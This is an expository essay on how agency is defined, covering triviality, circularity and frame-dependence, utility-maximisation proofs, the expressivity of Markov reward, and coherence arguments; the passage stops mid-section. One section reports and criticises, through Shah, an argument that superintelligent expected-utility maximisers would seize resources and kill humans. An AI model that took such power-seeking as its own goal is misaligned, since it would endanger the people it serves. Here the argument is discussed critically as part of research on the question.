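# Triviality, circularity and frame-dependence in definitions of agency

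## What should a definition of agency do, and in which ways can it fail?

An agent is a system that acts towards goals, and agency is the property that makes it one. Biologists apply the word "agent" to cells and animals, economists to firms and consumers, and computer scientists to robots and programs. Almost everyone agrees that an adult human is an agent and that a rock is not. There are many disputed cases in between, and existing definitions, some in ordinary words and some in mathematics, differ on where among them agency starts.

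The most obvious use of a definition of agency is to sort agents from everything else. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) begin *Defining Agency* with a small robot moving around an arena, a protocell pumping ions through its membrane, a bird gliding on the wind, and the tremors of a patient with Parkinson's disease. They ask how anyone could scientifically justify a yes or a no for any of these. A second use is prediction, since someone who knows that a thing is an agent, and knows its goal, can often predict what it will do without looking inside it. Mathematicians and computer scientists also want to prove things about agents, and a theorem needs a definite class of objects to be about. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) prove that, under stated assumptions, an algorithm can work out from experiments which variables in a causal model are an agent's decisions.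 A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others, from which one can compute the effects of interventions. They want this result because researchers use such models to analyse the safety of machine learning systems, and a modeller who puts the agent in the wrong place will get the analysis wrong.

These uses are in tension, because a definition has to capture what scientists and ordinary speakers already mean by the word and also be exact enough to apply. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that strict definitions easily come out too narrow or too broad. Ideally, they say, someone given a model with no indication of what its variables stand for could use the definition to separate the system from its environment, find the norms the system has to satisfy and decide whether it is an agent, all "almost automatically". They concede that their proposal is not yet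 complete.

### A thermostat and a rock

The owner of a living-room thermostat has set its dial to 20 degrees. Once a minute, the thermostat measures the temperature and turns the heater on or off. A rock on a hillside lies still until something dislodges it, and then it rolls down.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supply a vocabulary that fits both. At each time step, the system receives an observation and returns an action. The history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far; after three minutes the thermostat's might be "18, on; 19, on; 21, off". A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every possible history. The thermostat's policy is to be on below 20 and off otherwise, so it depends only on the latest reading. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and a system that maximises it picks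 the action with the highest expected number. Orseau and colleagues use the step-by-step version, also known as a reward function, which gives each step a number, and they add these numbers up over time. A reward function for the thermostat might give 1 for every minute the temperature is within a degree of 20 and 0 for every other minute.

The rock also has a policy if we treat the slope and the pushes it receives as its observations and its movements as its actions, because Newtonian mechanics then gives the rule that maps observations to actions. So having a policy cannot be what makes something an agent. If anything separates the thermostat from the rock, it has to be the relation between the policy and some goal.

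Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), approached that relation through prediction. One can take the physical stance and predict what a thing will do from its physical constitution and the laws of physics. One can take the design stance and assume that it will work as its designer intended, as people do with alarm clocks. Or one can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicting that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The intentional stance correctly predicts that the thermostat will turn the boiler off once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. However, Dennett's earlier paper *Intentional Systems* notes that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction.

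Dennett then claims that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is, in the fullest sense, a believer. He immediately asks whether this excludes anything. One could ascribe to the lectern in his lecture room the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, and this would correctly predict that it stays put. One could equally ascribe to the rock a desire to be at the bottom of the hill. Dennett answers that such ascriptions add no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the beliefs and desires to fit.

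That excludes the rock, but it seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is. An engineer can predict the thermostat without attributing beliefs and desires to it, and a sufficiently good physicist could do the same for a human being. Dennett rejects this conclusion, arguing that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. Martians who could calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order would still miss a real pattern if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

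Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which real representation begins as a thermostat is made more complex. On his account, a simple thermostat has at most half a dozen beliefs, and they are barely about temperature, because the same mechanism with other attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As it gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, there are fewer and fewer other jobs it could do. He thinks the differences are of degree, but enormous by the time we get to people.

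### Four conditions

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes the puzzle of the rock and the thermostat from Dennett and analyses it using four conditions, drawn largely from Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must meet all four. It must be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. It must be the source of its own action. It must have a goal or norm that regulates its interactions with the environment. And it must steer adaptively towards that goal, selecting its outputs in response to its inputs.

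The thermostat can meet all four conditions. Its casing can serve as a boundary, it trips the switch itself, the dial sets its goal, and its behavior varies with the temperature reading. The rock has a surface, but it seems unlikely to meet the second condition, that it produce its own actions. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, where the energy came from the ball and its operator. The rock is more like the wall, because gravity pulls it downhill. Yet each of these answers depends on a choice, such as whether to put the heater inside the thermostat's boundary, and Abel and colleagues argue that this is true of all four conditions.

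Barandiaran and colleagues set three stricter conditions. The first, individuality, requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane. A boundary drawn by an observer does not count. The second, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to modulate its exchanges with the environment. They chose this weak requirement after trying stronger ones. Requiring the system to supply the energy for an action would mean that a gliding bird is not acting. Requiring statistical influence would hardly distinguish a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it, since gravity governs nearly the whole descent in both cases.

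Normativity, the last of the three conditions, requires that the system regulate those exchanges by a norm of its own. A norm is something a system can fail to meet, so the laws of nature are not norms for planets, which cannot fail to follow them. The Parkinson's patient is an individual and the source of the tremor, but no norm guides the movement, so the tremor is not agency. A kitten warmed by its mother has the right kind of norm, keeping its temperature within livable bounds, but its mother is the one regulating the temperature, so this is not agency either. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

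Abel and colleagues list adaptive steering as a separate condition, but the 2009 definition treats it as part of acting by a norm. Under that definition, an agent is a self-sustaining network of processes that adaptively modulates its coupling with its environment, where "adaptively" means that the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system. This requires much more than outputs that vary with inputs. The thermostat does not maintain itself by switching the heater, and its norm comes from whoever turned the dial. It therefore fails the 2009 definition, although it can satisfy the four conditions as Abel and colleagues word them.

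### Criterion, degree and comparison

Definitions also differ in the kind of result they give. The simplest classify a system as either an agent or not. Barandiaran and colleagues give a definition of this kind, as do Kenton and colleagues, who count a system as an agent if it would have followed a different policy had its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The thermostat also fails, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

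Other definitions return a quantity. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures one part of agency, the extent to which behaviour is aimed at an outcome. The score is how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, more or less competently, than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right, and the utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it misses. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based model predicts its behaviour with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

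The same calculation applies to a thermostat that faces cold and warm rooms equally often and flips its switch correctly four times in five. A rock modelled with only one possible output scores zero, since there is nothing to predict. Less intuitively, a thermostat wired backwards, which always heats a warm room, scores the maximum of 0.69, because the measure scores reliably minimising a utility function as highly as maximising it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this property and mention that giving worse-than-random policies a negative score would remove it.

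A definition can also take the form of a contest between two descriptions. Orseau and colleagues describe a "device" directly by its rule from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the goal it optimises. They start from even odds and apply Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour:

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

$M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the observed outputs, and $M_d$ is the corresponding probability for the device descriptions. A falling stone is classified as a device because Newton's laws directly give the parabolic shape of its path, which "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A result near one half would mean that the two descriptions do equally well, not that the system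 is half an agent. Kenton and colleagues object that this kind of comparison uses only a system's actual behaviour, and so may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

### Triviality, circularity and frame-dependence

A definition is trivial if every system in its domain satisfies it. For example, if an agent is any system whose behaviour maximises some utility function, then everything is an agent, including rocks and thermostats, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns zero to every outcome. A definition that admits thermostats, clams and chess programs is not trivial as long as it excludes something. Triviality also depends on the domain. "Has a policy" is trivial if the domain contains only systems with policies, even if it excludes systems in other domains. A graded measure has the same defect if it gives every system the same score.

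A definition of agency is circular if people can apply it only when they already know which things are agents. For example, suppose an agent is defined as a system that performs actions, and an action as a movement made by an agent. To decide whether a rock is an agent, we must then know whether its rolling is an action, which depends on whether the rock is an agent. Many definitions use words such as "action", "goal" and "perceives" without defining them, a practice that Barandiaran and colleagues criticise. An undefined word makes a definition circular only when it cannot be explained without referring back to agents.

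Frame-dependence is primarily a property of verdicts. The frame is the choices a verdict rests on: the variables in the model, the boundary, the time scale, and what counts as a goal or as adaptation. A verdict is frame-dependent if it changes when the frame changes but the system does not. For example, if any change of output counts as adaptation, a thermostat adapts every time it switches the heater off, but if only a change of policy counts, it never adapts. Kenton and colleagues' example, which considers a thermostat with and without its designers, is less clean because one could reply that moving the boundary changes which system is being discussed. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and also base their case on the other conditions for agency. Unlike with triviality and circularity, there is dispute over whether frame-dependence is a defect at all.

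A definition is precise if it gives one answer for each input, but a precise definition can still be trivial, circular or frame-dependent. "Maximises some utility function" has an exact mathematical meaning but is trivial. An example of circularity uses influence diagrams, which are causal models whose variables are sorted into decisions, utilities and chance events. If we defined an agent as whatever sets the decision variables in such a diagram, every term would have a formal definition, but the definition would be circular because whoever drew the diagram already had to know which variables were decisions.

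The formula of Orseau and colleagues is mathematically exact, but its verdict still depends on the modeller's choices. It gives a definite probability that a system is an agent once someone has fixed the candidate goals, the candidate devices and the prior weight of each. One prior they consider penalises descriptions that take long to compute. They notice that this prior may make everything look like an agent, because the penalty counts the computing time of devices but not the planning time of agents. To compensate, they suggest lowering the prior weight of a goal whose description is $\ell$ bits long from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$. This guards against triviality, but the verdict on a borderline system such as the thermostat then depends on how large a reduction the modeller chose.

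## Does every behaviour maximise some utility function?

The definition of an agent as anything that maximises some utility function is trivial because "some" allows a different utility function for each policy. A rock counts as an agent under this definition, because we can look at its complete policy first and then write a utility function that the policy maximises.

Suppose a system runs for a fixed number of steps in an environment that sets the probability of each observation given the history so far. A utility function $U$ assigns a number to every complete history, and a policy maximises $U$ if no other policy has a higher expected $U$ in that environment. The claim is that every policy maximises some $U$. There are two proofs, and one establishes much more than the other.

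### Two proofs

The more informative proof builds the policy into the utility function. Let $\pi$ be a deterministic policy, meaning that it picks a single action for every history instead of a spread of probabilities, and define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ takes at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A system that follows $\pi$ produces only histories with utility 1, whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1, which no policy can exceed. The expected utility of any other policy is the probability that it never departs from $\pi$. For the thermostat whose policy is "on below 20, off otherwise", the history "18, on; 19, on; 21, off" has utility 1 and the history "18, on; 19, off; 21, off" has utility 0. For the rock, a history has utility 1 if the rock moves according to the laws of mechanics throughout.

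*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems on rewards learned from human feedback, uses the same device to argue that a good reward function exists. The function rewards a system every few steps if and only if its history lies in H, the set of histories in which the system behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, an optimal policy's histories will stay in H. The agenda adds that a learned reward model might be unable to represent such a function, or might need too much data to learn it. If we replace H with the set of histories that $\pi$ can produce, the reward function singles out $\pi$, however good or bad $\pi$ is.

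The other proof is the familiar argument that every policy maximises a utility function that is zero everywhere. It proves less because all policies tie. One could reasonably object that a system indifferent between all outcomes is not pursuing anything, and require an agent's policy to score strictly higher than its rivals. This requirement rules out the constant function but not $U_\pi$, under which any policy with some chance of acting differently from $\pi$ scores less than 1. The only policies that tie with $\pi$ are those that differ from it just in situations that never arise. These produce the same histories as $\pi$, so no utility function over histories could separate them.

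The step-by-step version of this construction can fail when a policy ends its own run. Suppose the system gets 1 point each time its action matches $\pi$, and $\pi$ tells it to switch itself off at the second step. Following $\pi$ earns 2 points. A system that refuses to switch off misses one point but can collect another at every later step, so $\pi$ is no longer the best policy. $U_\pi$ avoids this because a single departure from $\pi$ forfeits everything. Penalties avoid it too. For policies that depend only on the current state, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a proof that sets the reward to 0 for any action the policy might take in that state and −1 for any other. The policy then never incurs a penalty, however long it runs.

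### Policies that randomise

Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide between left and right. Its expected utility is halfway between the utilities of left and right. If left is worth more, a system that always goes left does better. If the two are worth the same, coin-tossing is optimal, but so is always going left, always going right, or using any other odds.

This carries over to longer histories. A policy that randomises is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random at the start and following it, so its expected utility is an average over those deterministic policies. The average reaches the maximum only if every policy that might be picked reaches it. A policy that randomises in a situation it has some chance of reaching is therefore never the only optimum. The penalty construction in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* can make a deterministic policy the only optimum,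 but a randomising policy ties with every other policy that takes only actions the randomising policy might take in the same situation.

Requiring a policy to be strictly the best for some utility function does exclude some behaviour, but unfortunately it excludes the coin-tosser and admits the rock. It also handles some plausible agents badly, such as MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, which goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If the mouse's policy maximises any utility function exactly, the mouse must be indifferent between getting the cheese and missing it, so going towards the cheese 20% of the time would be just as good. Their measure avoids this problem by allowing the mouse to pursue the cheese imperfectly.

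### A world with two rooms

$U_\pi$ depends on every action in the history. People often use "goal" more narrowly, to mean a state of the world such as a room at 20 degrees, and would not count "having pressed the buttons that I press" as a goal. If utility may depend only on the state of the world, the result fails even in a tiny example.

There are two rooms, A and B. At each step the system either stays where it is or switches rooms, and it receives a reward $r(A)$ or $r(B)$ that depends only on the room it is in. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each later reward, so that a reward $n$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^n$ of its face value. Write $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ for the highest total that a system can collect starting from each room. In room A, the two actions are worth

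$$\text{stay: } r(A) + \gamma V(A) \qquad\qquad \text{switch: } r(A) + \gamma V(B)$$

The reward for being in A appears on both sides and cancels. Switching is therefore strictly best in A only if $V(B) > V(A)$, and likewise in B only if $V(A) > V(B)$. These cannot both hold, so no reward on rooms makes "always switch" strictly optimal. "Always stay" requires the same two inequalities with the rooms exchanged, so it fails for the same reason.

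The other two policies are to settle in A (stay in A and leave B) and to settle in B. It is easy to choose rewards that make either one optimal. To make settling in A optimal, let $r(A) = 1$, $r(B) = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/2$. Then $V(A) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 2$ and $V(B) = 0 + 1/2 \times 2 = 1$, so a system does best by staying in A and leaving B at once.

| Policy | Reward on rooms only | Reward on rooms and actions |
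|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 1 in A, 0 in B | 1 in A, 0 in B |
| Settle in B | 0 in A, 1 in B | 0 in A, 1 in B |
| Always switch | none | 1 for each switch |
| Always stay | none | 1 for each stay |

*Rewards that make each policy strictly optimal*

"Always switch" can still tie for best, but only if $V(A) = V(B)$, which forces $r(A) = r(B)$ and so makes the reward constant again. If utility may depend only on rooms, two of the four policies are optimal only under the constant reward used in the one-line proof.

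A definition that restricts utility to states is therefore not trivial, but I doubt that it separates agents from non-agents in a useful way. If B is a ledge and A is the ground beneath it, a rock settles in A and meets the definition. A night guard who patrols two rooms, A and B, always switches and doesn't meet it. The guard would meet it if we let the state record the previous room as well as the current one, and gave a reward of 1 whenever the two differ. This reward depends only on the state, and it makes patrolling strictly optimal. But a reward of 1 whenever the two rooms are the same makes "always stay" strictly optimal too. How much the restriction excludes thus depends on what the modeller includes in the state.

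Some policies are still not covered when reward can depend on the action. Suppose a system alternates between staying and switching rooms, so that it visits A, A, B, B, A, A and so on. If reward depends only on the current room and action, the prospects from A are the same on every visit. Since the system sometimes stays in A and sometimes switches, it can be optimal only if both actions are equally good there. A system that always did the same thing in A would then do just as well. For the alternating policy to be strictly optimal, the reward has to depend on the history, or the state has to contain a memory of it.

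### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

In reinforcement learning, systems learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Much of the field rests on the idea that maximising a sum of rewards can capture anything we mean by a goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) test this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They study "Markov" rewards, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier.

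Abel and colleagues require more of a reward function than fitting one policy. In their thought experiment, Alice must choose a reward function that conveys a task to Bob, who maximises reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of sequences of states and actions. One reason to use orderings is that they can include preferences that a goal alone leaves out. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, Alice may prefer Bob to stand still rather than walk into the fire, although neither gets him to the goal. For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function can convey the task.

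One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the pair of coordinates. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. Suppose the walk may begin in any cell. If all four policies are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell, so a system that wanders aimlessly is optimal too.

Another example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. In the two-room world, only settling in A and settling in B satisfy this task. If both are optimal, staying and switching must be equally good in A, and equally good in B. "Always stay" and "always switch" are then optimal too, although the task forbids them. This happens because step-by-step reward determines the best actions in each state separately, while the task restricts which combinations of actions are allowed across states.

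Abel and colleagues' remaining example is a task with one acceptable policy, which differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the system never reaches. They judge a policy by its expected reward from the starting state, so the two always tie, which appears to contradict the penalty construction. The construction does rank one of them higher in the unreached state, but this never affects the total. This seems to me a weak objection to reward, since nobody watching the system run could tell the two policies apart.

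The two-room world also gives a sense of how common the failures are. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* considers it with a discount factor of one half, an equal chance of starting in either room, and rewards that may depend on the action. There are 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties, or 12 once we treat the two rooms as interchangeable. Only six of the 12 come from any reward function. A short calculation of how often each policy visits each room and takes each action explains the gap, because the four values always satisfy

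$$V_{\text{settle in A}} + V_{\text{settle in B}} = \tfrac{3}{2}\, V_{\text{always stay}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, V_{\text{always switch}}$$

So no reward function can rank both settling policies above the other two, or both below them. The equation also implies that if any three of the values are equal, the fourth must equal them too.

Abel and colleagues tested somewhat larger environments, usually with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used a linear program to search for a reward function that made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, no such function existed for some of the sets. The share of sets with a suitable reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although they caution that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose. More sets had a suitable reward function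 under a looser standard, which requires only that each acceptable policy be better than every unacceptable one. For example, no reward function makes exactly the policies that "use the second action in at most one state" optimal in their two-state environment, but giving less reward for the second action in both states ranks the three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one.

These limits hold for a fixed set of states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the proofs define tasks and rewards over the same state space. Using rewards with several components instead of one can also remove some of the limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

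These results do not save the definition of an agent as a maximiser of some utility function from triviality. A system meets that definition if its own policy is optimal for some utility function, regardless of which other policies tie with it or how the suboptimal ones rank. Where reward functions fail, they fail to capture those ties and rankings. The results do undermine the idea that a reward function can express everything someone might want from a system.

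### Fitting a sequence, fitting a policy and finding the goal

Three claims are easy to confuse: that one observed sequence of behaviour fits some utility function, that a whole policy fits one, and that we can discover a system's utility function by watching it.

The claim about a single sequence is the weakest. Given a record of what a system saw and did, we can assign utility 1 to that history and 0 to all others. At each step, the recorded action was then the only one that could still lead to utility 1. This works even for the coin-tosser, because a deterministic system could have produced the same record. But a single record doesn't determine what the system would do given other inputs. The log "18, on; 19, on; 21, off" fits a thermostat set to 20, but it equally fits a timer that turns the heater on for two minutes regardless of the temperature.

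A policy includes what the system would have done had the readings been different, so it distinguishes the thermostat from the timer. The definition is trivial if every policy fits some utility function, which is true or false depending on what the utility function takes as its input. If utility may depend on whole histories, every deterministic policy is strictly optimal for some utility function, and every randomising policy is tied for best under one. If utility may depend only on rooms, even some deterministic policies can only tie for best. Whether this triviality deprives coherence arguments of their force is a separate dispute.

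The claim about discovery is false for much the same reason that the claim about policies is true. If we can always construct a utility function that fits, we can usually construct many, and we cannot tell from behaviour which is the real one. Researchers know this from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to recover a reward function from behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell then characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). These always include the reward that is zero everywhere, which The Gradient's introduction to the field, *Learning from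 humans*, gives as an example of a solution that is "just silly". The problem is worse in practice because we typically observe only samples of an expert's behaviour and not the full policy, as Martin points out in lecture notes on Ng and Russell's method.

Banning the zero reward by name would not help much, because it has disguises. In the two-room world with a discount factor of one half, consider these rewards:

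- −0.5 for staying in A
- −1.5 for leaving A
- 0.5 for staying in B
- 1.5 for leaving B

Under these rewards, every policy that starts in A collects a total of exactly −1 and every policy that starts in B collects exactly 1, so the choice of policy makes no difference, even though the rewards look like the preferences of a system that enjoys moving from B to A and hates moving back. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* uses the general recipe in one of its proofs. It picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. The rewards above come from $\Phi(A) = 1$ and $\Phi(B) = -1$. Applying the same recipe to a sensible reward function gives infinitely many others that rank every policy in the same way.

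Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, though they add that some policies are optimal for more reward functions than others. The ambiguity remains when reward depends on the past. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies reward machines, small automata whose internal node tracks what has happened so far and helps determine the reward. Several machines can make the same policy optimal, so even an observer who knows how the system would act after every sequence of states cannot always identify the machine.

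Stronger assumptions about a system can narrow the set of utility functions that fit its behaviour. Cao and colleagues resolve the problem for systems that maximise reward plus a bonus for unpredictability (entropy regularisation). In a single choice, the best such policy picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the option's reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. If the mouse that goes for the cheese 80% of the time is a system of this kind, the cheese must be worth $\lambda \ln 4$, or about $1.4\lambda$, more to it than a miss. Its behaviour then shows both what it prefers and how strongly, whereas under exact maximisation the same behaviour could only mean indifference. This assumes that the mouse errs in precisely this way, which its behaviour in that one choice cannot confirm.

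Requiring a single utility function to fit a system's behaviour in several environments may not reveal its real goal. The requirement does constrain tasks, since Abel and colleagues show that Markov rewards can express some tasks in each of several environments separately but not with one reward for all of them. For a single policy, however, it can rule out the intuitive goal and keep a trivial one. A reward for time spent near 20 degrees fits the thermostat in an ordinary living room, but not in the room with the rewired heater that Kenton and colleagues describe. $U_\pi$ fits perfectly in both rooms, because it depends only on whether the thermostat follows its own policy. A repair therefore has to restrict which utility functions count, for instance by preferring simple ones.

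## What do coherence arguments show if every behaviour fits some utility function?

A coherence argument is meant to show that a system which does not maximise expected utility will accept avoidable losses. The usual example describes someone who is obviously making a mistake, but if every policy maximises some utility function, the argument seems to apply to no one.

Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one she prefers. She has an apple. A trader offers her a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. She accepts all three trades and ends up with the fruit she began with and three cents less. The trader can then start again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

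No utility function over fruit fits her choices. It would have to assign the apple a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple. If she reversed any one of the three preferences, she would have a ranking, and the money pump would no longer work.

A ranking is enough for choices between fruits, but not for choices between gambles. For those, people usually appeal to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns preferences between lotteries, such as an even chance of an apple or a cherry. It has four axioms:

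- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third lottery does not change which she prefers.

If her preferences satisfy all four, we can assign a utility to each fruit so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem doesn't restrict which fruit gets which utility.

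### Redescribing the fruit

The woman could reply that the trader has described her options too coarsely. To her, an apple when a banana was on offer is not the same thing as an apple when a cherry was on offer. She then has six options instead of three, and she prefers

- an apple when a banana was on offer to a banana when an apple was on offer,
- a banana when a cherry was on offer to a cherry when a banana was on offer, and
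- a cherry when an apple was on offer to an apple when a cherry was on offer.

No option appears twice, so there is no cycle, and her choices fit a utility function that assigns 1 to each option she takes and 0 to each she declines. She spent the three cents on three swaps, each of which she thought was worth more than a penny. Katja Grace (2021) gives an everyday example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris and then come home.

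Including the menu in the description of the fruit is a step towards utility functions over whole histories, and it likewise means that coherence no longer excludes any behaviour. A defender of coherence arguments needs a limit on redescription that allows the traveller's choices to count as coherent but still makes the woman's choices of fruit incoherent.

John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), proposes that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His character Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. It is cowardly only if he has turned down mountaineering, and it is reasonable to care about cowardice. Staying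 at home after turning down mountaineering therefore counts as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and Maurice's preferences are consistent. The presence of a banana doesn't make an apple any better or worse, so the woman's preferences are still inconsistent under this rule. Broome's rule requires someone to decide what it is rational to care about. The axioms were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary, and they are hard to make about a system very unlike us.

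James Dreier, in *Rational Preference* (1996), explains why her behaviour alone cannot show that her preferences are inconsistent. She can never choose between "an apple when a banana was on offer" and "an apple when a cherry was on offer", because she cannot have faced both menus in the same choice. No choice of hers could therefore show that she is indifferent between the two. Repeating an offer doesn't help either, because Tuesday's banana is a different banana from Monday's. On Dreier's view, her preferences are inconsistent if she does not herself distinguish between the apples. This allows for odd tastes, but it requires knowing how she thinks about her options. We can ask a person, but with most other systems we would have to look inside.

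### Shah's argument

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) turns the same problem against an argument about advanced AI. In a comment on Grace's essay, Shah recalls that he used to hear the argument frequently, in roughly this form:

1. We will have superintelligent systems.
2. A superintelligent system will follow principles of rationality, so it will satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
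3. We can therefore model it as an expected utility maximiser.
4. It will therefore pursue subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, and kill us all.

Shah objects to the last step because every policy maximises some utility function, yet some behaviour is not goal-directed. His examples are a robot that constantly twitches, a system that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and a system that follows a table listing a randomly chosen action for each history. Maximising some utility function therefore cannot show that a system is goal-directed.

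He does not define "goal-directed" and relies on intuition for the second premise. The argument he is attacking still fails, however, because, as Grace points out in her reconstruction, not all behaviour is dangerous, so any sense of "goal-directed" broad enough to cover all behaviour is too broad to imply danger.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it might contain an accurate model of the world and know how to bring about different outcomes without this knowledge ever affecting what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but then the conclusion rests on facts about the builders and not on rationality alone. He makes an exception for systems that explicitly represent and maximise a utility function. He expects most of these to be goal-directed, because an explicitly represented function has to be relatively simple.

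Some of the early disagreement was about the word "imply", which the title of Shah's essay used to contain instead of "entail". In the discussion of Grace's essay, Rob Bensinger suggested "entail" as one alternative, because people often use "imply" to mean "make likely" and Shah was talking about logical consequence.

Shah concedes that expected utility maximisation has content if we know what a system would have chosen in other circumstances. The outcomes also have to stay fixed. Suppose we know which fruit the woman would take from every possible pair, and we do not let her redescribe them. With three fruits there are eight possible patterns of choice, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. With ten fruits there are 45 pairs and $2^{45}$ patterns, and only about one in 9.7 million is a ranking. Coherence then excludes nearly every pattern, but it allows all 3,628,800 rankings of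 the ten fruits and favours none of them. Shah therefore still thinks that coherence does not imply danger without further assumptions about the world or the utility function.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* also argues that coherence can be a non-trivial requirement in a simple enough setting. It begins with a program that computes the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. If the program has stored 3 and 5 as consecutive results, the next entry must be 8. We can detect a wrong entry without knowing what anyone wants the numbers for. Similarly, if a system stores an estimate of how good each situation is, its estimate for one situation can be inconsistent with its estimates for the situations it can reach from there.

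A more charitable reading of coherence arguments assumes that the system already has a goal. Given that assumption, the theorems show that expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model for the system. On this reading, Shah refuted a claim that the defenders never made. Shah accepts that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think, but maintains that many readers thought they showed more. In his comment, he mentions a talk that states the assumption by saying that the AI is programmed with "objects of concern", though listeners could easily miss it. If the more charitable reading is correct, coherence arguments cannot supply a definition of agency, because they apply only to things we have already identified as having goals.

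### Is there a coherence theorem?

A more radical objection is that the argument relies on a claim no theorem establishes, namely that any system we cannot represent as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from axioms and does not involve losses. The fruit cycle shows how intransitive preferences can lead to losses, but completeness is harder to defend this way.

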